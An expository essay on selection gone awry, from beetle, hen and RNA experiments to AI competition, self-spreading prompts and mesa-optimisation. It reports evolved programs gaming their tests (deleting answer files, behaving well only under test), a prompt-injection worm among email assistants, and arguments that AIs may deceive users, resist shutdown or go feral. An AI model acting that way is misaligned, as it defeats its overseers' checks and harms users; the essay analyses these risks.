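Biologists had seen individual and group selection favour opposite outcomes long before they had these estimates. Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, kept many small populations of flour beetles. Every 37 days he founded the next set from the populations with the most adults or, in another treatment, from those with the fewest. Both treatments worked within three or four generations. In a control series he did not choose among populations, which left only natural selection among the beetles within each one. The average control population shrank from over 200 adults to about 50 over nine of these 37-day intervals.

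Ellen and colleagues summarise Wade's experiment as selecting individuals for larger populations and getting smaller ones, which makes it sound more like the hen example than it was. Wade did not select individual beetles, and could not have selected them for population size, because only a group has one. The controls do show that traits which help a beetle outbreed its neighbours can shrink their shared population.

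Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) later tested the role of relatedness more directly in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*. They selected for body weight at 43 days. They kept 16 birds in each cage, fed them once a day from a short trough, and left their beaks untrimmed. In one line, all the birds in a cage had the same father, while in the other, no two birds in a cage did. They estimated breeding values in both lines with the same statistical method, which ignored social effects.

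The researchers hatched new birds every three weeks and counted each hatch as a mini-generation, about a fifth of an ordinary generation. Over 18 mini-generations, weight rose by 1.30 grams per mini-generation in the kin cages (standard error 0.31) and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages (standard error 0.40), which is indistinguishable from no change. In the second half of the experiment, 6.6% of the birds in kin cages died, mainly from fighting and cannibalism, compared with 8.5% in mixed cages.

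The genetic estimates for these quail explain most of the tenfold difference. The direct variance was 24.6 and the covariance −1.2, so with 15 unrelated cage-mates the numerator of the accuracy is $24.6 - 15 \times 1.2 = 6.6$. The variance of the total breeding value was about 223, nearly all of it due to the birds' effects on one another. Among half sibs, a quarter of that variance enters the numerator, which rises to about 61. The kin cages also benefited from the statistical method, which uses relatives' records to judge a bird and so took her cage-mates' weights into account whenever they were her relatives.

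The researchers recorded a weight of zero for any bird that died before weighing. In a mixed cage, a killing lowered the estimate for the victim's family but didn't affect the killer's record. In a kin cage, the victim and the killer had the same father, so the death lowered the estimate for the killer's own family.

### Selecting whole cages

William Muir had already tried the more drastic remedy of selecting whole cages of hens. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a line of White Leghorns that he began in 1982. He housed each father's daughters together in a cage of nine and kept or rejected the family as a whole. An unselected control line lived in single-bird cages.

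Yearly mortality in the selected line fell from 68% in generation 2 to 8.8% in generation 6, close to the 9.1% among controls living alone. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, and the number of eggs per hen originally housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the increase in eggs came from hens living longer, since the rate of laying rose only from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 hen-days.

These figures compare different years, and cannibalism is very sensitive to conditions. Ellen and colleagues report a 20% difference in survival between birds of the same generation at two locations. The controls cannot rule out such an effect, because they were caged alone and had no other hens to peck them. Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper with the same main title, provide better evidence from a side-by-side comparison. After seven generations, they kept the selected line alongside the unselected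 stock and a commercial strain, all with intact beaks and some in 12-hen cages. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You*, gives mortality at 58 weeks as 20% for the selected line, 54% for the unselected stock and 89% for the commercial strain. The selected hens still did worse than the earlier generation had done in cages of nine.

Muir's 1996 summary of the experiment mentions only the group-selected line and the unselected control, though the experiment is often retold as a comparison of two selection methods. In ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson writes that Muir also bred from the best hen in each cage and that egg production collapsed as the hens turned into "psychopaths". Muir and colleagues wrote in 2013 that individual selection from the same base population worsened survival, but they gave no figures.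 The quail therefore provide stronger evidence than the hens against breeding from the best individuals.

### What group selection costs and when it works

When breeders select whole families, few families contribute to the next generation, so inbreeding rises and useful gene variants disappear by chance. Breeders could avoid this by filling cages with unrelated birds, but group selection then becomes much less accurate, because each hen accounts for only a ninth of the cage average the breeder judges her by.

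A compromise is to select individual birds but give some weight to their cage-mates' performance. Muir and colleagues calculate that for their quail, giving the mates a fifth of the weight of a bird's own record would achieve nearly the full benefit of group selection, provided the birds are at least half sibs. Another method is to house the candidates alone and judge them by relatives in family cages. Ellen and colleagues tried this within a commercial breeding company for six generations, with modest results. Hens from the line selected for long survival outlived those from a line selected for short survival by 26 to 29 days in the three generations where both existed. Their differences from unselected hens were 13, −12 and 19 days. Survival records arrive late in a hen's life, so the breeders had to mate most birds before knowing much about how long the birds' relatives survived.

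In one experiment, breeding from the birds that were seen to peck least reduced feather pecking significantly in three generations. But watching for pecking takes too much time in a commercial flock. Hens also differ genetically in how likely they are to become victims, which this method doesn't measure.

In nature, group selection needs conditions that biologists have mostly thought rare. Groups must be small and made up of close relatives, few animals can move between them, and failed groups must die out completely. Yudkowsky's *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) illustrates how narrow these conditions are with a simulation. Each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace a fifth of the animals that die. Unselfish animals lose 3% of their fitness, and groups made up entirely of them do twice as well as selfish groups. The two types coexist under these settings,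 but doubling either the group size or the fitness loss eliminates the unselfish type.

A breeder can impose all of these conditions, since she decides which birds live in a cage and whether any of them leave offspring. But she cannot use group selection to get a trait that the group's score does not require. Some mid-twentieth-century biologists, including Vero Wynne-Edwards, expected group selection to produce animals that limit their breeding so as not to exhaust their food. When Wade selected whole populations for having few adults, cannibalism contributed to the result, since eating the young keeps numbers low as well as laying fewer eggs does. Yudkowsky describes adults that ate eggs and larvae, while Wade's own tests also found changes in fertility, development time and body weight.

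### Why ordinary breeding still works

A reader of *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* objected that the hen experiment was designed to produce this effect. The reader wrote that breeders of cows, wheat and apples mostly ignore social effects, yet yields still rise every year. The record supports this, since milk output per cow in the United States doubled between 1905 and 1965 and has doubled again since. *Importance of genetic progress and of selection experiments in poultry* (Maijala, 1984) also found considerable genetic progress in practical poultry breeding, judging by comparisons with unselected flocks.

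The formula for accuracy allows for such success. Individual selection goes wrong only if the covariance between direct and social values is negative enough, and for many traits the covariance is close to zero or positive. The result also depends on how the hens are kept. A hen alone in a cage can raise her egg count only by laying more eggs, and a hen with a trimmed beak can do less damage to her neighbours. Under these conditions the egg count is a good measure of what the farmer wants, and harmful tendencies can remain in the flock without affecting the count. They become visible when commercial hens with intact beaks share a cage.

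Commercial breeders also rely less on individual performance than the objection supposes. Laying-hen companies evaluate a rooster by keeping his daughters together in small groups, and Ellen and colleagues point out that these tests include social effects even if nobody models them. WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments*, a trade article, describes companies that spread these family groups over different farms and types of housing. Some of the reliable progress therefore comes from keeping relatives together, as in the quail experiment.

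### Enron's ranking of its staff

Following GreyThumb.blog, Yudkowsky compares the hens to Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Under Jeff Skilling, Enron ranked its employees every year, dismissed the bottom 10% and gave the top performers large raises. According to the blog, this selected for aggression and dishonesty among traders, whose results depended on one another, and overall productivity fell.

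A trader's individual results leave out any harm he does to his colleagues, just as a hen's egg count leaves out her effect on her cage-mates. But the comparison includes no measurements of how much traders harmed each other and no similar firm without the ranking, and its author introduces the key steps with "I'm sure" and "probably". It therefore does not establish that the ranking caused Enron's failure.

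It also does not separate selection from incentives. The hens' behaviour changed because the breeder chose which hens had daughters, not because the hens knew their eggs were being counted. A trader who understands the ranking can start cheating immediately, even if nobody is dismissed. One reader of the post objected that Enron simply rewarded the wrong conduct and that evolution added nothing to the explanation. That seems right for traders who changed their behaviour deliberately. Selection would matter to the extent that honest traders left and aggressive ones stayed, with neither group changing its behaviour. Only personnel records could show how much of that happened.

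### Digital evolution

Programmers who evolve software or simulated creatures write the scoring rule themselves, so they can later work out exactly what it rewarded. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects stories from researchers whose experiments surprised them. The collection shows in some detail how such surprises happen, but it cannot show how often, because the stories were chosen for being surprising.

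In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. He wanted them to walk or crawl, so he scored their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The early winners were tall, rigid creatures that fell over, which converted their height into speed. Some added a somersault to travel further. Ten seconds was too short for the scores to separate walking from falling. Sims fixed the test by giving each creature time to collapse before scoring began, and his later creatures became famous for how they moved.

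GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, had to fix a program that sorted lists. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the scoring program compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring program then gave every candidate full marks, which ended selection for any kind of repair.

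A case from a 1997 university course resembles that of the pushy hen. Students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that was meant to become skilled at the game and was scored on its number of wins. It learned to open with a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. These forfeits were valid wins, so the score rewarded crashing an opponent as much as outplaying it.

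Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to copy themselves faster, even though he had added a test specifically to prevent this. The organisms were small programs that copied themselves with occasional mutations. To study how they coped with high mutation rates, Ofria needed their copying speed to stay constant. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

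Copying speeds stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else. These programs had no beliefs about tests or about Ofria. Any mutant that stopped copying when it received those inputs survived, and its descendants inherited the response. A system can therefore behave well only when it is being tested, even if it isn't pursuing the score in the way the holidaymakers with step counters did.

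Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing a single test, and if it passed, it could copy faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by replacing the separate test with a system that tracked how fast each organism copied itself in the main population and removed any that would have outpaced its ancestors.

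## Does selection favour the simplest thing that gets copied?

Muir wanted more eggs from his hens, and Ofria wanted his digital organisms to copy themselves at a steady speed. In 1967, Sol Spiegelman's group at the University of Illinois ran a selection process that rewarded only fast copying. They started with the genetic material of a virus, and after 74 rounds they had a much shorter molecule that could no longer produce a virus.

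### Spiegelman's experiment

The virus, Qβ, infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Its genetic material is a single chain of RNA, a relative of DNA made of four kinds of unit called nucleotides. *The Three Faces of Riboviral Spontaneous Mutation* describes its three genes: one for a protein that binds the virus to its host and later bursts the host open, one for the coat, and one for part of the replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. The replicase copies only RNA that it recognises. According to the National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969*, a bacterium contains some 10,000 other free RNA molecules, so an enzyme that copied any RNA would hardly ever copy the virus's.

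In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman put viral RNA into a tube with purified replicase and nucleotides. After 20 minutes at 35°C, they moved 0.02 ml into a fresh 0.25 ml mixture of replicase and nucleotides without RNA. They made 74 such transfers. The RNA had no coat to build and no cell to infect, and the experimenters supplied the replicase. The type of RNA that had made the most copies by each transfer made up most of the next sample. The group shortened the time between transfers in stages, from 20 minutes to 5, so that fast copiers kept their advantage.

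After the fourth transfer, the tubes produced no more infectious RNA. Synthesis sped up sharply between the eighth and ninth transfers, and by the ninth Mills and colleagues found no new RNA of the original size. The chains kept getting shorter in steps, and the group estimated that the final one had lost 83% of the original. Ichihashi and Yomo (2016) point out in *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* that it had lost all three genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises.

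The final RNA multiplied about 15 times as fast as the viral RNA, since new RNA accumulated 2.6 times as fast by weight and each chain was 17% as long (2.6/0.17 ≈ 15). Shortening alone would account for a factor of about 6 (1/0.17), so Mills and colleagues infer that the final RNA also worked better with the replicase. Being short was not enough, since the replicase cannot fully copy random fragments of the viral RNA.

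The outcome matched the experimenters' intention. They had asked what would happen to RNA that only had to multiply as fast as possible, and they expected it to shrink. Biebricher (2007), in *Mutation, Competition and Selection as Measured with Small RNA Molecules*, recalls that some mocked the experiment as "a search for the best carcass".

### How short did the RNA become?

Later accounts disagree about how much the RNA shrank. The National Library of Medicine gives a drop from 3,300 nucleotides to 470, while *Viruses and Evolution* gives one from 4,217 to 218. Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, wrote that the 1967 variant had kept 550 of the original 3,600 nucleotides.

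The group had only an estimate of the starting length, and the modern figure for the Qβ genome is 4,217 nucleotides. The 1967 measurements support the group's figure for the final length. Mills and colleagues compared how fast the molecule moved through a gel with the speeds of RNAs of known size, and estimated its mass at about 170,000 daltons. At roughly 320 daltons per nucleotide, that is about 530 nucleotides.

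The figure of 218 seems to belong to another molecule. Sumper and Luce (1975), in *Evidence for De Novo Production of Self-Replicating and Environmentally Adapted RNA Structures*, attribute it to one of the RNAs that appear when researchers incubate the replicase without adding any RNA. The best figures for the 1967 experiment are therefore 4,217 nucleotides at the start and about 550 at the end. These figures give a loss of 87% and would put the gain in copying speed at about 20-fold rather than 15-fold.

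*Viruses and Evolution* also describes the 74 transfers as 74 generations, but each transfer diluted the RNA 12.5-fold. Recovering from that takes about 3.6 doublings, so the whole experiment covered about 270 doublings.

Biebricher raises a more serious doubt, because the enzyme preparations of the time contained traces of RNA and different experiments produced suspiciously similar winners. If a short contaminant took over a tube, the fastest-copying RNA still won, but it did not descend from the virus by losing genes.

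### The argument from copying

Spiegelman's result suggests a general argument about anything that a designer makes and a selection process then copies:

1. Copying rate decides what persists.
2. Any feature that copying does not need is a cost, because it slows copying down.
3. Copying does not need the designer's goal.

It follows that selection removes the designer's goal. All three premises held in Spiegelman's experiments, if "the designer's goal" means the ability to infect bacteria. How far they hold elsewhere varies widely.

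The first premise is close to exact when nothing the RNA needs is scarce. Each type of RNA then grows exponentially at its own rate $k$, so its numbers multiply by $e^{kt}$ in time $t$. Biebricher compares two types, one of which copies ten times as fast as the other. While the slow type multiplies by 10, the fast type multiplies by $10^{10}$, so a single stray strand of the fast type can ruin an experiment.

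But replicating molecules also break down, and Duim and Otto (2017) point out in *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* that survival depends on how fast a molecule forms relative to how fast it decomposes. A molecule that copies itself slowly but lasts can therefore outlive one that copies itself quickly but falls apart. This refines the first premise by replacing copying rate with net growth. It also means that features that only protect a molecule still help it survive.

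### What copying needs

The second premise is plausible for a long chain like the Qβ genome, because the replicase has to copy every nucleotide, but it is less plausible for shorter chains. Sumper and Luce found RNAs of about 180 and 140 nucleotides that multiplied more slowly than the usual product, which has about 200. Biebricher's account of the mechanism helps explain this. The slowest step is the release of the original chain after copying, so removing more nucleotides need not save much time. The original and the copy also have to fold separately, because the replicase cannot copy either of them if they stick together as a double strand. A stretch of RNA that encodes no protein can therefore still be necessary for its effect on folding.

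What helps RNA get copied also depends on its surroundings. Levisohn and Spiegelman showed this by giving RNA only 2% of the usual amount of C, one of its four nucleotides, for ten transfers and then 1% for another forty. At 1%, the new variant doubled in 1.16 minutes, while a variant selected under normal conditions took 1.81. The new variant's length had hardly changed, and C made up 24.8% of both variants, so it hadn't become faster by shortening or by using less C. Levisohn and Spiegelman suggested that it folded differently, which changed how the enzyme handled scarce nucleotides. It also did better than the older variant when any of the other three nucleotides was scarce.

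They then added tubercidin triphosphate, a faulty substitute for another nucleotide that slows copying. After further transfers, the RNA's doubling time with the inhibitor fell from 4.1 minutes to 2.0. Without the inhibitor, the old and new variants both doubled in 1.0 minute, so the RNA had acquired a specific resistance. Ichihashi and Yomo describe a similar experiment with ethidium bromide, in which the RNA became resistant after 25 transfers through three small mutations. Some of Sumper and Luce's RNAs even multiplied only when the inhibitor acridine orange was present.

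The second premise is true by definition if "not needed for copying" means "does not help copying in these conditions, and takes up time or material", but false if the premise means that selection always favours the shortest or simplest molecule. The experimenters got drug-resistant RNA by adding a drug, without having to know how RNA might resist it.

### Parasites in test tubes and in Tierra

A function can be necessary for copying and still disappear if neighbours supply it. Ichihashi and Yomo's group showed this by adding the cell's protein-making machinery to Spiegelman's system. The experimenters no longer supplied the replicase, so the RNA had to carry a working gene for it. In an ordinary tube, copying declined and was undetectable after 17 rounds. Most random mutations in the gene made the enzyme useless, but an RNA with a broken gene used the enzyme produced by the others and multiplied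 just as well. Small parasitic RNAs that had lost the gene but kept the recognition sequence also appeared, and multiplied faster than the full-length chains.

The group then divided the mixture into oil-covered droplets about two thousandths of a millimetre across, with roughly one RNA in each. An RNA with a broken replicase gene could no longer be copied by another RNA's enzyme, and parasites reached only a minority of droplets. After 30 rounds, copying per round had risen more than a hundredfold. After 128 rounds, the RNA had 38 mutations but was almost its original length, and its replicase gene still worked. The droplets favoured a working gene in roughly the way Muir's cages favoured hens that tolerated one another. The second premise therefore needs qualifying, because selection keeps a function if the carrier's *own* copying depends on it.

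The ecologist Thomas Ray had seen parasites of this kind in software. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote one ancestor, 80 instructions long, which measured its own length, reserved space for a daughter and copied itself there. Random errors supplied variation, and a routine called the reaper deleted programs, mostly old ones, as memory filled up. Programs only 45 instructions long soon appeared. They had no copying routine and ran a neighbour's instead, so they could not reproduce alone.

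Hosts then evolved resistance to these parasites, and parasites evolved ways around it. Some hosts, which Ray called hyper-parasites, took over a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves. The shortest program that could reproduce without help had 22 instructions and did so almost six times as fast as the ancestor. This resembles Spiegelman's result, but in Tierra the penalty for extra instructions was part of the scoring rule, because Ray could decide how much processor time a program received for its length. Short programs had an advantage if every program got the same amount. That advantage disappeared if time was proportional to length, and long programs had the advantage if time increased more than proportionally.

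Parasites can also make a population more complex. Kamiura, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity*, simulated RNAs in 3,000 droplets and counted how often every type survived for 100 rounds. Two hosts seldom survived together, because the better copier drove out the other. A host and a parasite survived together under a much wider range of conditions. Adding a second parasite to that pair never let all three survive, but adding a second host often did, provided it resisted the parasite.

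Measurements on RNAs from the group's earlier experiment fit this pattern. The first host copied itself with a coefficient of 2.3, and its enzyme copied the parasite with a coefficient of 6.7. The second host copied itself more slowly, at 2.0, but its enzyme did not copy the parasite. The parasite held back the faster host, which left room for the slower one. The RNAs in that experiment eventually formed a network of three hosts and two parasites.

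Kamiura and colleagues measure complexity by the number of interdependent types, so their result does not show that individual molecules kept gaining abilities. In a 2017 review, Duim and Otto wrote that no one had yet built a molecular system that keeps producing new functions indefinitely. The RNA work shows that selection for copying does not always simplify what is copied, but it gives no reason to expect that such selection generally produces complexity.

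### When someone else decides what to copy

The third premise held for Spiegelman's RNA because his group passed on a sample of whatever was in the tube. They could instead have chosen which RNAs to pass on, as researchers do in SELEX, a standard laboratory method. They expose a random mixture of RNAs to a target, wash away those that do not stick to it, and copy the rest. Sticking contributes nothing to the copying reaction, but RNAs that do not stick leave no descendants. Chang C. Liu, in a review of *Protein engineering* (2026), treats Spiegelman's experiments as a forerunner of the use of evolution as an engineering tool.

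However, control over copying has to be complete. Ichihashi and Yomo describe a system in which RNA was supposed to multiply only if it could carry out a particular joining reaction on itself. After 300 transfers, Wright and Joyce had an RNA that was 10,000 times better at the reaction. In another experiment with the same kind of system, an RNA named RNA-Z, which could not perform the reaction at all, took over within hours because it was copied by a quicker route.

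Domestication is an everyday example of a designer controlling what gets copied. Wild wheat spreads its grains by dropping them when they ripen. Farmers mostly gathered grains that were still on the plant and sowed some of those, so wheat that kept its grains became common. This trait is a serious handicap in the wild, but in a field it gets the plant sown again and is also what the farmer wants.

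Rye seems to have entered the same fields as a weed. According to the botanist Nikolai Vavilov, farmers who cleaned their seed removed the weeds they could tell apart from wheat, and so unintentionally favoured rye with wheat-like grains. They controlled the copying of rye as firmly as that of wheat, but their sorting rewarded resemblance to wheat. Luckily for the farmers, rye later turned out to be a useful crop. The third premise therefore fails to the extent that the people who decide what to copy can recognise what they want.

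### AI systems that compete for use

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will evolve by natural selection, which will favour selfish ones. He starts from a version of Lewontin's conditions, which are variation, retention and differential success. AI systems vary because many developers build many different ones. Each new system retains much from earlier ones through reused code, shared data or imitation of a successful rival, so retention does not require anything like birth. Their success differs because some systems win more users and leave more successors than others.

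The step to selfish traits depends on competition. A company that lets its AI system act with little supervision may work faster than a cautious rival, which then has to do the same or lose business. Over many rounds, the systems that spread are those good at being adopted and kept. Deceiving people, gathering resources and being hard to switch off can all help. Hendrycks uses "selfish" as biologists do of genes, for traits that promote their bearer's spread at the expense of others, whatever its motives. He also doubts that the usual causes of cooperation among animals would protect people. Kinship would lead AI systems to help each other rather than people, and they would gain from exchanging favours with people only if people had something to offer.

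Spiegelman's RNA was copied faster when it was shorter, but Hendrycks's argument does not need the second premise in that form. A neural network's parameters take up the same space whatever goals they give the system, so copying a considerate system takes no longer than copying a ruthless one. If being considerate puts a system at a disadvantage, it must do so through the system's behaviour, for instance when it turns down profitable requests or spends time checking its work. Some of these habits will lose customers and others will attract them.

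In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich attack the third premise. They accept that the development of AI may meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but they think this settles little. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, which treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree along several dimensions. These include how faithfully offspring resemble their parents and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Bacteria competing in a dish come close to the paradigm case. Boudry and Friederich argue that a process moves away from it the more that intelligent agents with foresight direct it.

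In their view, AI development is closer to domestication. People choose which systems to build on, and they can choose for docility, obedience and lack of aggression, as breeders have done with dogs. Fierce competition between companies does not change this by itself, because the companies compete to supply what customers want. Selection would favour selfishness only if being selfish helped a system spread, and a customer who notices that an assistant works against her has a reason to drop it.

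This reply seems right but incomplete. Hendrycks's three conditions do not imply selfishness, just as Lewontin's conditions did not imply that dogs would be fierce. But the reply assumes that customers notice selfish behaviour, and Vavilov's rye prospered because farmers did not notice it. A company that tries out an assistant for a month selects for looking docile during that month. Customers may also want things that harm other people, such as a sales agent skilled at manipulation. Even if each buyer selects competently for what it wants, the public can then end up with systems it would not have chosen.

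OpenAI's GPT-4o is a small example of user preference deciding whether a model persists. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it introduced GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days because many users complained. Some of them had become attached to it. A trait that made users attached to the model helped keep it in service, though the model need not have aimed at this. It's hard to say whether that counts as good domestication.

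Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If highly capable AI systems "go feral", reproducing on their own without human supervision, they would compete in a fully Darwinian way and could be a grave danger to human societies. The third premise would then hold again, since copying would no longer need anyone's approval. The RNA experiments suggest that such systems need not become simple. A program that spread by itself would need to obtain computing power and avoid deletion, so selection could preserve considerable skill at both. Nothing would preserve its concern for people unless their cooperation still affected how often it was copied.

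### Text and personas that spread

The text that steers an AI system is short and anyone can copy it, unlike the system itself, which is large and guarded by its owners. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrates such copying with email assistants that run on language models. An email contains instructions that lead the assistant to repeat them in the messages it writes. The next recipient's assistant stores the message and may later include the text in a reply to someone else. The text depends on the language model to copy it, much as the parasitic RNA depends on another molecule's replicase. The demonstration shows that text can multiply in this way, but not that it evolves, because the researchers designed the text to spread and ran it in a test set-up.

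People can also do the copying. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) collects posts by chatbot users, mostly of GPT-4o, whose conversations had brought out a named persona that often talked about spirals, recursion and awakening. Some of these users published "seeds", prompts that a reader can paste into another chatbot to bring out a similar persona. Others founded forums or wrote manifestos, often with text from the chatbot. If personas that encourage users to post seeds are copied more than those that don't, this is selection for getting copied, and users' interests matter only to the extent that they affect posting.

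The posts are good evidence that people passed such prompts around, but weaker evidence of selection. Lopez went looking for cases, so the collection doesn't show how common they are, and nobody has measured whether personas that urge users to spread them spread more than others. The personas may also resemble one another because the models drift towards similar themes on their own. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' abilities and risks, describes two copies of Claude talking freely. They tended to drift towards gratitude and spiritual themes, although no one had given them a seed.

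Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2025) found a more general version of such drift in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They had a chain of language models each rewrite the previous model's text, and properties such as the text's positivity moved towards values typical of the model. This drift belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, because the text changes as it is passed on, even if every version leaves the same number of copies. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that gives fresh chatbots different versions of a seed and counts how many users pass each one on.

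### Why gradient descent is different

The parts of a network do not copy themselves, so no part can crowd out another by copying faster. Spiegelman's result therefore does not apply directly to training, and we cannot infer from the RNA's loss of its coat gene that a network will lose the designer's goal.

Gradient descent also differs from Spiegelman's experiment in what happens to unneeded parts. The coat gene made the RNA slower to copy in every round, whether or not anything used it. Plain gradient descent doesn't change parameters that have no effect on the score, so a network can keep an unused ability through a long training run without any penalty.

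It can still lose that ability in two ways. First, many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so parameters that don't improve the score fade away. This resembles a penalty on unneeded features, but the designer adds it and can remove it. Second, training can damage the ability by changing parameters it shares with the behaviour being trained, so a simple ability may be lost while a complicated one survives.

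Under some kinds of training, the replicator equation describes how the probabilities of a policy's behaviours change, but a short or simple behaviour has an advantage only if it gets more reward or starts out more likely. Neural networks do tend to be biased towards features that are easy to learn, but this is because of how they learn, not how long copying takes. Evolution strategies are closer to Spiegelman's experiment because they make many noisy copies of a model, though all the copies take equally long to make.

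Copying resumes between training runs, when developers choose which model to build on and whose output to use as training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a language model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards. The effect depended on both models starting from the same base. The researchers had not selected for a preference for owls, and the numbers contained no reference to owls. If a developer had several such models and picked the one best at mathematics, its preference for owls could spread to the next model in the same way as the white paws.

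## Does human evolution show that trained minds miss their target?

Debates about artificial minds often turn to the selection process that produced human beings. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, summarises the usual argument before criticising it:

1. Evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness, as their use of contraception shows.
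3. Therefore, if we train a mind for some goal X, we should not expect it to pursue X.

Inclusive fitness counts the copies of an individual's genes that reach the next generation through its own offspring or through its help to relatives. Relatedness determines how much a relative's extra offspring count compared with the individual's own. Relatedness concerns only the genes that vary within a species, as Yudkowsky explains in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), so chimpanzees are not kin in this sense, although they share about 95% of a person's genes. A full sister has a relatedness of one half because she has an even chance of sharing any given variant. A gene that leads a woman to have one child fewer can therefore spread if it helps her full siblings to have more than two extra children between them.

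### Many drives instead of one goal

In his essay, Yudkowsky asks why human brains do not simply aim at inclusive fitness. A mind with that single goal would eat without needing hunger, because it would know that starving people leave no descendants. It would also lose interest in sugar as soon as sugar became bad for reproduction. He thinks such a mind is possible in principle, and explains its absence by the order in which things evolved.

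Animals learned from rewards long before they could plan far ahead. No early animal could foresee that eating fat in autumn would keep it alive through winter and let it mate in spring, but one that found fat tasty would learn to look for it and tend to leave more offspring. Selection built up many such rewards, for food, sex, allies, helping siblings and satisfying curiosity. Each reward came soon after the behaviour and correlated with reproduction in the long run.

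When our ancestors became able to reason about distant consequences, they used this ability to pursue what they already found rewarding. That required a fairly small change to the brain, whereas replacing all their rewards with the single goal of maximising fitness would have meant rebuilding it. They also could not have represented that goal, because people have had the idea of natural selection for less than two centuries. Someone who set out to maximise fitness without knowing what contributes to it would have done badly.

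Each of these drives is a proxy for fitness. An earlier post, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), takes its title from a remark by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. They held that organisms carry out the behaviours that evolution gave them and do not work out what would maximise fitness now. Taste buds that led people to sugar and fat when both were scarce now lead them to ice cream.

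Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) restated the argument in machine-learning terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A base optimiser is a process, such as gradient descent, that searches for a network that scores well on a base objective. That network may itself search through possible plans and pick those that do well by some criterion. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", and its criterion the mesa-objective. A designer optimises a bottle cap to hold water in, but the cap is not an optimiser because it does not search through plans. Most organisms, including plants, also just follow fixed responses. Human brains do search through plans, so in these terms evolution is a base optimiser that produced mesa-optimisers.

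The base optimiser keeps a network because it scores well in training, which does not guarantee that the network's objective matches the base optimiser's outside training. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of making the two match the inner alignment problem, and they give the human decision not to have children as a possible example of a mismatch. Their argument does not depend on this example. In a footnote, they describe evolution as an evocative analogy and "to some extent, an existence proof", but warn that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny.

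### Breeding moths for colour

Sotala objects to the first premise, arguing that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself the trait selected. His example is a breeder who likes pale moths. One gene, with a light and a dark version, controls the moths' colour. Every moth carries two copies of it, and each moth that breeds contributes 100 copies to the next generation.

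| | Two light copies | One of each | Two dark copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moths | 36 | 48 | 16 |
| Moths that the breeder finds pale enough | 36 | 36 | 8 |
| Light copies passed on | 3,600 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Dark copies passed on | 0 | 1,800 | 800 |

The light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, so its fitness is 5,400/120 = 45. The dark version goes from 80 copies to 2,600, so its fitness is 32.5. The light version's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. If the moths mate at random and the breeder keeps the same standard, average fitness then rises from 40 to about 41.9, because more of the moths are pale enough to breed.

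The breeder is selecting for paleness, in Sober's sense, and it would be odd to say that she is optimising her moths for fitness. The figures of 45 and 32.5 measure how much her choices favour paleness. If she came to prefer dark moths, the dark version would have the higher fitness. Something similar happened to the peppered moths of England. Pale moths were better hidden from birds until factory soot blackened the cities, after which dark moths were better hidden. When the air became cleaner, pale moths became common again.

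Sotala adds that selection does not even reliably raise average fitness. If some bushes evolve trunks, they do well by shading their neighbours, but once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another and have less energy left for fruit. Bacteria can evolve in a cycle. A strain that makes a toxin and its antidote kills its rivals. Once only immune bacteria remain, making the toxin wastes energy, so the bacteria lose it, and later they lose the antidote for the same reason. A strain that makes both then has the advantage again.

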